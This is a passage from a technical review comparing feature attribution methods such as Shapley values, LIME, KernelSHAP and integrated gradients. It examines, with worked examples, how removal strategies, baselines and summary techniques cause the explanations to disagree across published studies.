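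The last two approximate the conditional distribution, so they fill in values that usually accompany the remaining features. The summary techniques were the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, adding each feature alone, removing each feature alone, and "mean when included", which scores a feature by the average output over all subsets that contain it.

Covert and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between explanations for 256 people, comparing methods that differed in only one of the two choices. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values and about equally close to the scores from adding or removing each feature alone. Mean when included was far from all the other techniques. They explain that it averages the outputs themselves, whereas the other four average a feature's marginal contributions, which are the changes in output when the feature is added to a subset.

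Averaging outputs also changes the scale of the scores. The table shows the results of applying all five techniques to the earlier study-room model, $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, with all three objects present.

| Summary technique | Book, desk, lamp | Euclidean distance from Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (3.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 |
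| Add each object alone | (3, 0, 0) | 1.15 |
| Mean when included | (3.5, 2, 2) | 1.89 |
| Remove each object alone | (5, 2, 2) | 2.31 |

If we add 10 to the model's output for every input, the other four techniques return the same scores as before, but the mean-when-included technique returns (13.5, 12, 12). Its distance from the Shapley values rises to 18.8, though the order of the objects does not change.

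In fact, mean when included is a rescaled Banzhaf value. By the earlier formula for LIME on images with equally weighted masks, the Banzhaf value $\psi_i$ is twice the difference between mean when included and $\bar v$, the average output over all subsets. Mean when included therefore equals

$$\bar v + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i$$

When calculated exactly with the same removal strategy, the two techniques always rank the features identically, but the Euclidean distance between them can still be large. With 12 features and an average output of 0.2, the constant $\bar v$ alone produces a distance of 0.69, for a model with outputs between 0 and 1. The census distances are therefore not evidence that mean when included picks out different features.

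The constant $\bar v$ also affects Covert and colleagues' map of all 30 methods. They joined each method's 256 explanations into one list of 3,072 numbers, then plotted the 30 lists on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points spread out most. The methods that use mean when included again differed most from the rest. $\bar v$ probably accounts for much of that separation, because it enters all 3,072 of their numbers. Subtracting each explanation's average score before drawing the map would remove $\bar v$.

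### Removal strategies on the census data

The removal strategies formed a clearer pattern. Default values and uniform removal gave very different explanations from the other four strategies, whose explanations were relatively similar and clustered tightly on the map. Covert and colleagues argue that these four all approximate the conditional distribution. The two marginal strategies gave nearly identical explanations. They attribute this to the features depending only weakly on each other, or to the model not capturing that dependence.

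Weak dependence between features could also explain the whole cluster. The product of marginals, the joint marginal and the conditional distribution would be identical if the features were fully independent. The cluster therefore provides little evidence about how these strategies compare on data with strong dependence, such as images.

Using a default value for a feature can give a different score than averaging over the data, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a model returns $x^2$, and $x$ is −1 for half of the people and 1 for the other half. The model returns 0 for the average $x$, which is 0, but its average output is 1. For a person with $x = 1$, using the average $x$ as the default gives the feature a score of $1 - 0 = 1$, while averaging the output over the data gives it a score of $1 - 1 = 0$.

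Of our five methods, these results bear only on KernelSHAP and LIME. They provide no evidence about vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, because none of the 80 methods uses gradients. KernelSHAP corresponds to the Shapley value with joint marginal removal. LIME was not among the 30 methods, but with equal weights and no penalty its regression returns Banzhaf values. The closeness of Shapley and Banzhaf values suggests that this version of LIME would agree well with KernelSHAP if both removed features in the same way. By default they remove features differently, so the census results suggest checking first how each one removes features when the two disagree.

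### Digits and genes

Covert and colleagues next explained a 14-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. They combined the same five summary techniques with five removal strategies, omitting the strategy that uses separate models. This time they explained the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, instead of the prediction itself.

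The 25 methods differed more on the digit image than on the census data. Uniform and product removal often gave noisy maps. Default removal replaced pixels with zeros, so pixels that were already zero received a score of zero, even where an empty area helped to distinguish a four from a nine. With the surrogate, the Shapley values looked most like the scores from adding each pixel alone, while removing each pixel alone gave mostly noise. Covert and colleagues judged these similarities by eye from a single digit. The data, the model and the explained quantity had all changed since the census experiment, so the greater divergence has several possible causes.

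Strong dependence between pixels is one plausible cause. Suppose two pixels are exact copies, and either one is enough to raise the model's output from 0 to 1. With conditional removal, adding either pixel alone scores 1, because it reveals the other. Removing either alone scores 0, because the other copy reveals it. The Shapley value gives each pixel 0.5. Summary techniques that agree on weakly dependent features can therefore disagree completely on data like this.

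Sampling error may also have contributed. In one test on 100 digits, Covert and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores and measured how much the loss rose. The result depends only on the order of the pixels, so mean when included and the Banzhaf value would get the same result if both were calculated exactly. With zeros as the replacement throughout, mean when included got 9.5 and the Banzhaf value got 5.6. Hundreds of pixels form far too many subsets to evaluate, so the scores were estimated from a sample of subsets, and the two sets of estimates evidently ranked the pixels differently.

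The last dataset contained measurements of gene activity in tumours from 510 breast cancer patients. Covert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 100 genes to predict the tumour's subtype. Here each method scored the genes once for the whole dataset instead of once per patient. Most methods ranked the gene ESR1 first.

For this comparison they used Pearson and Spearman correlation instead of Euclidean distance. Adding each gene alone now differed most from the other techniques, and mean when included correlated with the Banzhaf value, as the formula above predicts. Shapley values again resembled Banzhaf values, and also the scores from removing each gene alone. By rank correlation, Shapley values computed with different removal strategies were more similar to each other than to other summaries computed with the same removal strategy. So the summary technique mattered more than the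 removal strategy on the gene data, whereas on the census data the wrong removal strategy was enough to make a method differ from the others.

### Later tests of the two choices

No one seems to have repeated the whole experiment, but other researchers have tested parts of it. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested the summary technique in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, comparing Shapley and Banzhaf values on four datasets with the same removal strategy. They trained a boosted ensemble of many trees and a single deep tree on each dataset. The table gives the average number of swaps needed to turn the Shapley ranking of the top ten features into the Banzhaf ranking.

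| Dataset | Boosted trees | One deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 0.34 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.73 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 3.08 | 6.39 |

Two unrelated rankings of the same ten features differ by 7.1 swaps on average. The rankings were therefore nearly the same for three of the boosted models, but agreed hardly better than chance for the deepest single trees. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute much of the poor agreement on deep trees to rounding errors. Two programs for computing Shapley values disagreed on the health insurance tree, and on an artificial tree more than about 50 levels deep, the errors were larger than the true values. These errors make it hard to tell how much the two techniques themselves differ on deep trees.

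Karczmarz and colleagues also found nearly identical charts of average importance for the boosted models, but such charts can hide differences between individual explanations. This is implied by their proof that, when a model has yes/no features, all combinations of them are equally common, and each feature always pushes the output in one direction, all techniques that average marginal contributions produce the same average absolute score for any given feature.

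Suppose a model outputs $x_1x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1. At (1, 1), adding $x_1$ alone raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, so $x_1$ scores 0.25. Removing $x_1$ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so it scores 0.5. But the average absolute score over all four inputs is 0.25 for both techniques. Agreement on average importance is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than agreement on single predictions.

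*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) states that Banzhaf values often rank features in much the same order as Shapley values, but it cites earlier work for this and adds no new test.

Changing the removal strategy, however, can change which features an explanation emphasises. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, kept the Shapley value fixed and compared seven ways of removing features, on models of house prices, polymer properties and HIV drugs. For one 1,360-square-foot house, marginal removal attributed −$97,000 to the floor area, while conditional removal attributed −$316,000. Across the housing data, marginal removal emphasised the house's quality grade, while conditional removal emphasised its floor area.

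Even two versions of marginal removal disagreed. The version that drew replacements from all the training data emphasised grade, while the version that drew them from a few typical cases summarising the data emphasised floor area. On the census data, by contrast, marginal and conditional removal had formed a single cluster. So sharing the Shapley value does not guarantee similar explanations, and neither does sharing the general idea of marginal removal.

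### Simulated data with known effects

In 2024, Koenen and Wright studied the gradient-based methods that the 80 combinations leave out. They simulated data so that they knew how much each of 12 features contributed to every outcome, then trained neural networks to predict the outcome. They repeated this 200 times with newly trained networks so that no result depended on a single network. They also compared several ways of scaling continuous features and encoding categorical ones.

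Reference-based methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley-based methods such as expected gradients gave nearly the same scores once the baseline was set to the feature averages. Plain gradients did not track the features' effects on individual cases. Koenen and Wright plot the correlations between scores and effects but don't print the values, so the similarity can't be stated exactly.

The simulated data made this outcome likely. Each feature had a separate effect, so a network that learned the data perfectly would be a sum of one-feature functions:

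$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_{12}(x_{12})$$

On such a function, integrated gradients and the Shapley value with the same baseline $x'$ both give feature $i$ the score $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. If a Shapley-based method instead averages over many baselines from the data, the score becomes $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$. For each feature, the two scores differ by the same amount in every case. If $x'$ is the vector of feature averages, that amount is zero for a linear effect and the variance of $x_i$ for $g_i(x_i) = x_i^2$.

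So the close match between the two methods mainly confirms that the networks learned roughly additive functions and that the software approximates the formulas well, neither of which is guaranteed by a proof about an ideal function. But because the data contained no interactions, the simulations could not show how differently the two methods divide interactions among features.

The result for plain gradients also depends on the shape of the effects. For a linear effect, the derivative is the same for every case, so it cannot reflect differences in the contribution between cases. For $x^2$, the derivative is $2x$. If $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1, the correlation between $2x$ and $x^2$ is zero when the mean is 0 and 0.94 when the mean is 2. A gradient can therefore correlate strongly with a contribution on part of a curve without measuring it.

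Many programs use a baseline of zeros by default, so scaling a feature can change what the baseline represents without the user noticing. Zero stands for the feature's average if we standardise it by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, but for its lowest value in the data if we rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Encoding has a similar effect. If each category has its own column, a baseline of all zeros describes a case that belongs to no category. Two researchers who run integrated gradients with the same settings can therefore measure attributions against different reference points if they prepared the data differently.

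*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), an earlier benchmark, found the same division between methods on data with realistic correlations. It used additive functions of simulated sea-surface temperatures and concluded that vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad estimate sensitivity, which is not the same as attribution. According to a later summary in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025), vanilla gradients had practically no correlation with the true contributions, and SmoothGrad gave very similar results. Integrated gradients and occlusion performed almost identically to gradient × input. The methods therefore grouped by explanation target again with different data and a different research team, though the functions again had no interactions.

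### Do baselines cause most disagreement?

Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in the baseline cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods. This conclusion can only apply to methods that measure contributions. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad have no baseline, so changing the baseline can't make them agree with integrated gradients.

In *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) directly tested how the choice of baseline affects explanations. They trained a network to estimate the underlying global temperature, excluding natural variation such as El Niño, from a map of one year's temperatures. The network estimated 15.4°C for 2022. They explained this prediction with integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, using four baselines for each method.

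Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline, but the maps changed greatly from one baseline to another. With a baseline of zeros, the scores had to add up to about 15.4°C and fell mostly on the tropics and mid-latitudes. With the average map for 1850–80 as the baseline, they had to add up to only 1.3°C, and the Himalayas became one of the most important regions. A user who compared integrated gradients under the first baseline with Deep SHAP under the second would find a large disagreement caused by the baselines rather than the methods.

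This is good evidence for Koenen and Wright's claim when models are close to linear. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the simple, nearly linear task is why the methods agreed so well. They found very similar results with a deeper network, but adding layers doesn't make the learned function less linear if the task doesn't require it. The comparison also covers only one prediction.

On a model with interactions, the gap between the methods under a shared baseline depends on where that baseline is. For the earlier example $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1):

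| Shared baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Gap per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.29) | (0.56, 0.31) | 0.02 |

The scores for integrated gradients change by less than 0.1 between the rows, which is smaller than the gap between the methods when the baseline is zero. Moving the baseline halfway to the input nearly closes that gap, because the model is closer to linear over a short distance. Feature averages are usually closer to a typical input than zeros are, unless the data are already centred. So if two methods produce more similar scores after both switch to feature averages, the cause could be either the shared baseline or the shorter distance to the input. An experiment could separate these explanations by moving a shared baseline towards the input in steps.

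The claim that baselines cause "most" disagreement is therefore plausible for additive and nearly linear models, where integrated gradients and Shapley methods give nearly the same attributions once they share a baseline. Neither study establishes the claim for models with strong interactions.

### Correlated features

Koenen and Wright's simulated features were also uncorrelated. Krell and colleagues tested correlated features, using additive functions of 460 grid cells on a map of sea-surface temperatures. They increased the correlation between cells in steps, trained several networks at each step, and explained the networks with vanilla gradients, gradient × input and KernelSHAP.

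Stronger correlation could make the explanations of different networks vary much more, even when the networks predicted equally well. Krell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the networks, which can learn different functions when several cells carry the same information. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, networks that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average make the same predictions. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for them, respectively. Each pair sums to 1, which helps to explain why scoring patches of neighbouring cells made the explanations much more consistent. Researchers who compare methods on correlated data therefore need to apply every method to the same network, or they may mistake differences between networks for differences between methods.

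Krell and colleagues also tried LIME, but dropped it because its scores hardly agreed with the true contributions. This is surprising if the regression that LIME shares with KernelSHAP determines the explanation. On an additive function, LIME, like KernelSHAP, returns the exact contributions whatever weights it uses, provided it has on/off masks, no penalty and enough samples. The networks were close to additive when training data were plentiful, so LIME's failure probably came from settings other than the weights, such as how it replaces features, how many it keeps and how many samples it draws.

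## How much related methods agree on models used in practice

People who run two attribution methods on a trained model usually accept each package's defaults, so the methods differ in several design choices at once. To test whether related methods still agree more than unrelated ones, a study must compare pairs within a family and pairs across families, using the same model and the same measure of agreement. Few studies do all of this. Below, a family is a group of methods that use the same kind of computation, either gradients or perturbations, unless another criterion is named.

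### Tables, text and images in the first large comparison

Krishna and colleagues, who named the disagreement problem, ran all five methods and gradient × input on four datasets. Two were tables, COMPAS with seven features and German Credit with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and two tree ensembles. They used the gradient-based methods only on the logistic regression and the neural network. They also explained a network that sorts news items into four topics with 91% accuracy, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so sampling error should matter little.

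On tabular data, the gradient-based family split in two. Vanilla gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. The other four pairs in the family, including vanilla gradients with integrated gradients, consistently disagreed. The first two methods measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution. Logistic regression makes this split unavoidable, for the same reason as the earlier linear model. The split was not guaranteed for the neural networks, but it appeared there too.

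Data scientists saw the same division. Everyone who compared vanilla gradients with SmoothGrad on a COMPAS prediction thought the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who compared vanilla gradients with integrated gradients thought they disagreed.

Average agreement hides a lot of variation between predictions. For the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. At least one of the two closely related pairs is among those 14, so even methods that agree well on average sometimes give opposing rankings of a defendant's features.

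On news text, unlike on the tables, gradient-based methods agreed with each other more than with LIME or KernelSHAP. Vanilla gradients and gradient × input, which disagreed on the tables, shared 61% of their top 11 words. Unrelated lists would share about 25%, because 11 words are about a quarter of a typical item. The two methods may agree more on text because word vectors differ less in size than table columns do, so multiplying by the input changes the ranking less.

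Most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on text. That is low, but two unrelated rankings of 44 words would average only 0.02.

On text, LIME and KernelSHAP were less alike than their shared use of regression suggests. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. KernelSHAP's five correlations add up to 0.565, so its correlation with LIME was at most 0.57 unless it correlated negatively with some gradient-based method. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP counts equally in both averages, so the difference between them comes from the four gradient-based methods. LIME's correlation with those methods was 0.20 higher, on average, than KernelSHAP's.

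On images, the two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92. Even signed rank agreement, which requires the same feature in the same position with the same sign, was 0.82.

The choice of image segments made this easier. Krishna and colleagues used the outlines of labelled objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, and most of its images contain only a few labelled objects. With few segments, 100 random masks cover most of the possible combinations. If an image has just two segments, and both methods fit all four masks and fill in removed segments in the same way, LIME without its penalty and KernelSHAP must rank the segments in the same order. This is because, for both methods, the difference between the two scores equals the output with only the first segment showing minus the output with only the second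 showing.

The gradient-based methods scored pixels instead, and their scores hardly correlated with each other. Because the two families score different units, the image experiment doesn't compare methods across them. It therefore can't show whether LIME is closer to KernelSHAP than to integrated gradients.

Sarpong and Commey summarise these experiments by reporting median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A single figure like this leaves out the most useful result, which is that some pairs of methods agree reliably, others do not, and which pairs agree changes with the data.

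### One medical abstract per diagnosis

More recent work on text appears to support the idea that related methods agree. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with about 400 million parameters that sorts medical abstracts into five categories without training for the task. They compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and attention × gradient, which multiplies the attention weight of a token (a word or part of a word) by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. For each pair of methods, they computed the Jaccard index of the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

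SHAP and LIME had the highest average agreement, 0.31, followed by gradient × input and attention × gradient at 0.30. SHAP and attention × gradient had the lowest, 0.19. For two lists of 20 tokens, an index of 0.31 means about nine shared tokens, and 0.19 means about six. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from a 200-token abstract would share two on average, for an index of about 0.05. Some of the printed values, such as 0.500, are impossible for two lists of exactly 20, so some lists must have been shorter. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement is consistently highest within a family.

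However, methods in the same family agree only slightly more than methods in different families. Agreement averages 0.31 for the two same-family pairs and 0.26 for the other eight, a difference of about one token in 20. These averages treat occlusion as its own family, as the paper does. But occlusion measures how the output changes when tokens are removed, so by the usual definition it belongs with SHAP and LIME. Grouping it with them lowers the same-family average to 0.28 and leaves the cross-family average at 0.26.

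The averages also rest on only five abstracts, one per category, and those abstracts disagree about which methods are most alike.

| Category of the abstract | SHAP with LIME | Pair with the highest overlap | Average of all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 0.33 | SHAP, occlusion: 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Digestive system | 0.35 | Gradient × input, attention × gradient: 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 0.20 | LIME, occlusion: 0.38 | 0.24 |
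| Cardiovascular | 0.53 | SHAP, LIME: 0.53 | 0.28 |
| General | 0.14 | Gradient × input, occlusion: 0.29 | 0.17 |

The pair with the most overlap is different in every row. SHAP overlapped more with gradient × input than with LIME for both the nervous-system abstract (0.37 versus 0.20) and the general abstract (0.23 versus 0.14). The family effect for SHAP and LIME depends on the cardiovascular abstract, because without it their average overlap falls to 0.26, the same as the average across families.

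Gradient × input and occlusion had the third-highest average, 0.29, although one uses derivatives and the other removes tokens. In theory, the two should give somewhat similar results, because multiplying a derivative by the feature's distance to a baseline approximates the drop in output when the feature moves to that baseline, and occlusion measures such a drop directly. The match is loose here because occlusion inserted a mask token, whereas gradient × input implicitly compares each token's vector with zero.

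### Studies with two or three methods

Two related methods can choose nearly the same features and still rank them differently. On a credit-risk task, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall. The two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order, a Kendall correlation of only 0.43. With so few features, chance could produce this value (p = 0.18). The correlation covers only shared features, so it leaves out the most striking disagreement, which is that LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh for SHAP.

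The same study compared SHAP's rankings for the models in its ensemble. On average, two models shared 86% of their top ten features, and their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.78. Changing the model thus affected the ranking less than replacing SHAP with LIME did. These rankings reflect average importance, not importance for individual applicants.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides clearer support for the idea that related methods agree. It compared attribution scores for 116 features of a language model that judges the sentiment of sentences. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features. Two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and GA, correlated strongly with each other and only moderately with SHAP. The three Spearman correlations ranged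 from 0.42 to 0.80.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both divide a change in the output among the features, but they were not the closest pair. The correlations use absolute scores, so they do not measure agreement on the direction of each feature's effect.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, compared two gradient-based methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP (another name for expected gradients). The two ranked the recording channels almost identically by overall importance. For a single brief awakening, they agreed less about some channels, including the pulse, which ranked high overall. The study did not include a perturbation-based method, so the strong overall agreement could come from the shared use of gradients or from a model that relies on a few obvious channels.

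None of these studies ran all five methods, but most of the material for a larger comparison already exists. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues applied 17 methods to images and three-dimensional data and published 326,790 explanations. These methods include LIME, KernelSHAP, vanilla gradients and integrated gradients, but SmoothGrad appears only in a side experiment. The researchers tested whether 20 quality metrics rank the methods consistently, which is a separate question from whether the explanations look alike. Anyone reusing the explanations to compare the methods would first have to add up the pixel scores within each patch, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches.

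### Localisation on image grids

The best evidence that similar computation is a poor guide to similar explanations comes from images. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and used each method to explain the score of one class. A method's localisation score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the matching image, so evenly spread attribution would score 0.25. The researchers computed this score for 2,000 explanations per method, then calculated the Spearman correlation of the scores for every pair of methods.

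They sorted the methods into three families. The backpropagation-based methods included vanilla gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The perturbation-based methods were occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks. Activation-based methods such as Grad-CAM weight the activations of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, by their importance to the class.

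When all methods explained the whole VGG19 image classifier, the backpropagation-based and perturbation-based methods correlated moderately to strongly, both within each family and across the two, even though the families use different mechanisms. The activation-based methods correlated poorly with the other families and with each other, despite sharing a mechanism.

These are correlations of localisation scores, not of the maps themselves. Suppose two methods each put 70% of their positive attribution on the image of a dog, one on the head and the other on the tail. Their localisation scores are identical, but the maps have no highlighted pixels in common. If their shares rise and fall together over the 2,000 explanations, the correlation is 1. A high correlation therefore means that two methods score high on the same grids and low on the same grids, but they may still give different answers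 to a user who wants to know which part of the dog mattered. Localisation scores also ignore negative attribution.

The results changed when Rao and colleagues explained only the end of the network, treating the earlier layers as preprocessing and scoring the activations of the last convolutional layer. All methods then correlated moderately to strongly, including the activation-based ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that explaining the last few layers is much easier. In networks such as ResNet152, those layers are an average and a weighted sum, so the explained function is linear and integrated gradients with a zero baseline exactly equals gradient × input. VGG19 has more non-linear layers after its last convolutional layer, so the methods could differ more.

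Blurring had an even larger effect. Rao and colleagues blurred maps of the whole network with a filter 129 pixels wide. The table shows the correlation between these maps and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, before and after blurring.

| Method and network | Original map | Blurred map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
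| Gradient × input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Blurring raised the first correlation by 0.48 without changing the method's theory. That increase is almost ten times the largest family gap in the medical-abstract study, although the two measures differ. Blurring probably works by removing pixel-level noise. A filter twice as wide lowered all four correlations again.

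Blurring did little to improve the localisation of gradient × input on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which centres the activations between layers and so effectively randomises the signs of their contributions. Blurring then mixes positive and negative scores. When they added batch normalisation to VGG19, wider blurring filters no longer consistently improved the localisation of gradient × input. A design detail of the network can therefore determine whether two methods seem to agree.

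### The model, its confidence and the data

Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regressions. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods can go wrong in more ways. The curvature of the function may be another reason, as in the earlier example of $x^2$. The networks were slightly less accurate than the logistic regressions, correctly classifying 73% of COMPAS cases and 64% of German Credit cases, so higher accuracy does not explain any added disagreement.

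Agreement was also sometimes lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, partly because the rank agreement expected by chance is 1/20 on German Credit and 1/7 on COMPAS. On two larger tables, with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated substantially less with the other methods on the largest table. That could be a family effect, or sampling error due to 128 features allowing vastly more masks than 20.

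How much methods agree can depend on the model, even when the methods and data stay the same. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) used nine models each to classify time series from welding, machining and heartbeats. Some models read the raw series, and others read a sequence of codes that each stand for a short stretch of it. For each model, the study averaged the cosine similarity between up to five methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and the absolute values of plain gradients. On heartbeats, the average ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the model. Simple networks that read codes had the highest values. Each average combines all pairs of methods, so it doesn't show whether methods in the same family agree more than others.

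These high averages may not be far above chance. The gradients in this study have no signs, and RISE scores cannot be negative. RISE is a version of "mean when included", so a large constant can dominate its scores. The cosine between a constant list and a long list of random scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.87. If the researchers also removed the signs of the other methods' scores, unrelated explanations could easily produce averages like those in the study.

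The results on the machining data are a reason to be suspicious of high agreement. For two of the models, altering the segments that the methods ranked highest hurt performance practically no more than altering random segments. Under random alterations, both models had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy over both classes) of 0.49, which a model would get by always choosing the class that makes up 96% of the data. The methods' average agreement on these two models was still 0.83 and 0.84.

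Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues argue that agreement rises with the model's certainty. In their study, the model recognised 86% of tumour abstracts but only 6% of general ones, and the methods' average overlap was 0.33 on the tumour example and 0.17 on the general example. All five methods selected "metastatic" in the tumour abstract, but no token appeared in all five lists for the general one. A dominant word could plausibly make methods from different families agree.

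But the success rates are based on 1,000 abstracts per category, while each overlap comes from a single abstract that the model classified correctly. The four specific categories also don't follow the pattern exactly. The model recognised fewer digestive abstracts than cardiovascular ones (77% against 84%), yet the digestive example had the higher overlap. A proper test would compare overlap with the model's confidence across many abstracts in the same category.

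In a July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned three networks to classify chest X-rays. All three reached nearly perfect scores on a standard measure of how well they separate the classes. Elangovan and Ting then used two activation-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to explain each network's classifications at two stages of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They compared the earlier and later maps from each method, but did not compare the two methods' maps with each other.

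Their main measure was the Jaccard index of the highlighted areas, but they also report the correlation between the full maps.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Two methods from the same family can support different conclusions about which network to trust. Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. The effect of switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ also varied by diagnosis. For InceptionV3, it lowered the overlap from 0.720 to 0.404 on COVID-19 images but only from 0.767 to 0.725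 on images of lung opacity.

The correlations complicate this conclusion because, under each method, they rank the three networks in the opposite order from the overlaps. ResNet50V2 ranks first by correlation under both methods. One possible cause is the size of the highlighted areas. Two random areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.18 if each covers 30%, so a network with broad maps can seem stable even when the pattern inside them changes. Elangovan and Ting ask researchers to name the attribution method whenever they claim that explanations are stable, but their results suggest that the similarity measure matters at least as much.

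## Traces that a method leaves on its explanations

A method can produce regularities in all its explanations that persist when the input and the model change. These regularities are called method-specific structure. Regularities can also come from the model, the input or the random numbers that some methods draw.

Changing one thing at a time helps to identify the source of a pattern in a heatmap. Suppose heatmaps of dog photographs are bright along the dog's outline. If the bright outline disappears when we randomise the network's weights, it depended on what the network had learned. If it stays, and an edge filter that uses no network also produces it, it probably comes from the photograph. If it moves when we rerun the method with a new random seed, it comes from sampling.

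A method's trace is usually a rule and not a fixed picture. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, but the photograph determines where the black pixels are. The formulas of the five methods lead us to expect these traces:

| Trace | Methods | Cause | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for features at their baseline value | Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, approximately LIME | Switching the feature off changes nothing | Averages over several baselines |
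| Flat patches | LIME and KernelSHAP on images | One score per segment | Segments of a single pixel |
| Fine grain | Vanilla gradients | Derivatives jump between neighbouring pixels | Models with smooth gradients |
| Less grain | SmoothGrad | Averaging over noisy inputs | Few samples |
| Same number of non-zero scores each time | LIME with a cap $K$ | The cap | No cap |
| Different scores on each run | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP | Random noise or masks | All masks evaluated |

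### Zeros

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, because its formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the delta. KernelSHAP with a single baseline also gives these features zero, because adding such a feature to any set of features doesn't change the model's output. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad don't produce these zeros, since the derivative at a black pixel can be large even when the baseline is black.

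When the features are superpixels, replacing a patch leaves the image unchanged only if the whole patch already matches its replacement. LIME by default fills a patch with its own average colour, so a patch of cloudless sky in a single shade of blue scores about zero, even if the model relies on blue skies.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the baseline's effect on explanations of photographs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, although the network recognised the animal. With a baseline of another colour, it failed to highlight pixels of that colour instead. The article also gives a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, but receives a score of zero because the baseline is also zero. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) makes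 the more general point that the scores do not reflect whatever the input and the baseline have in common. In physics data, for instance, a rotation angle of zero still carries information because it specifies a direction.

Changing the baseline usually doesn't remove this trace, but it changes which pixels score low. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to score low, so the map mostly highlights fine detail. If it is a random image, the low scores fall on scattered pixels that happen to match it. Averaging the results over many random images largely removes these low scores.

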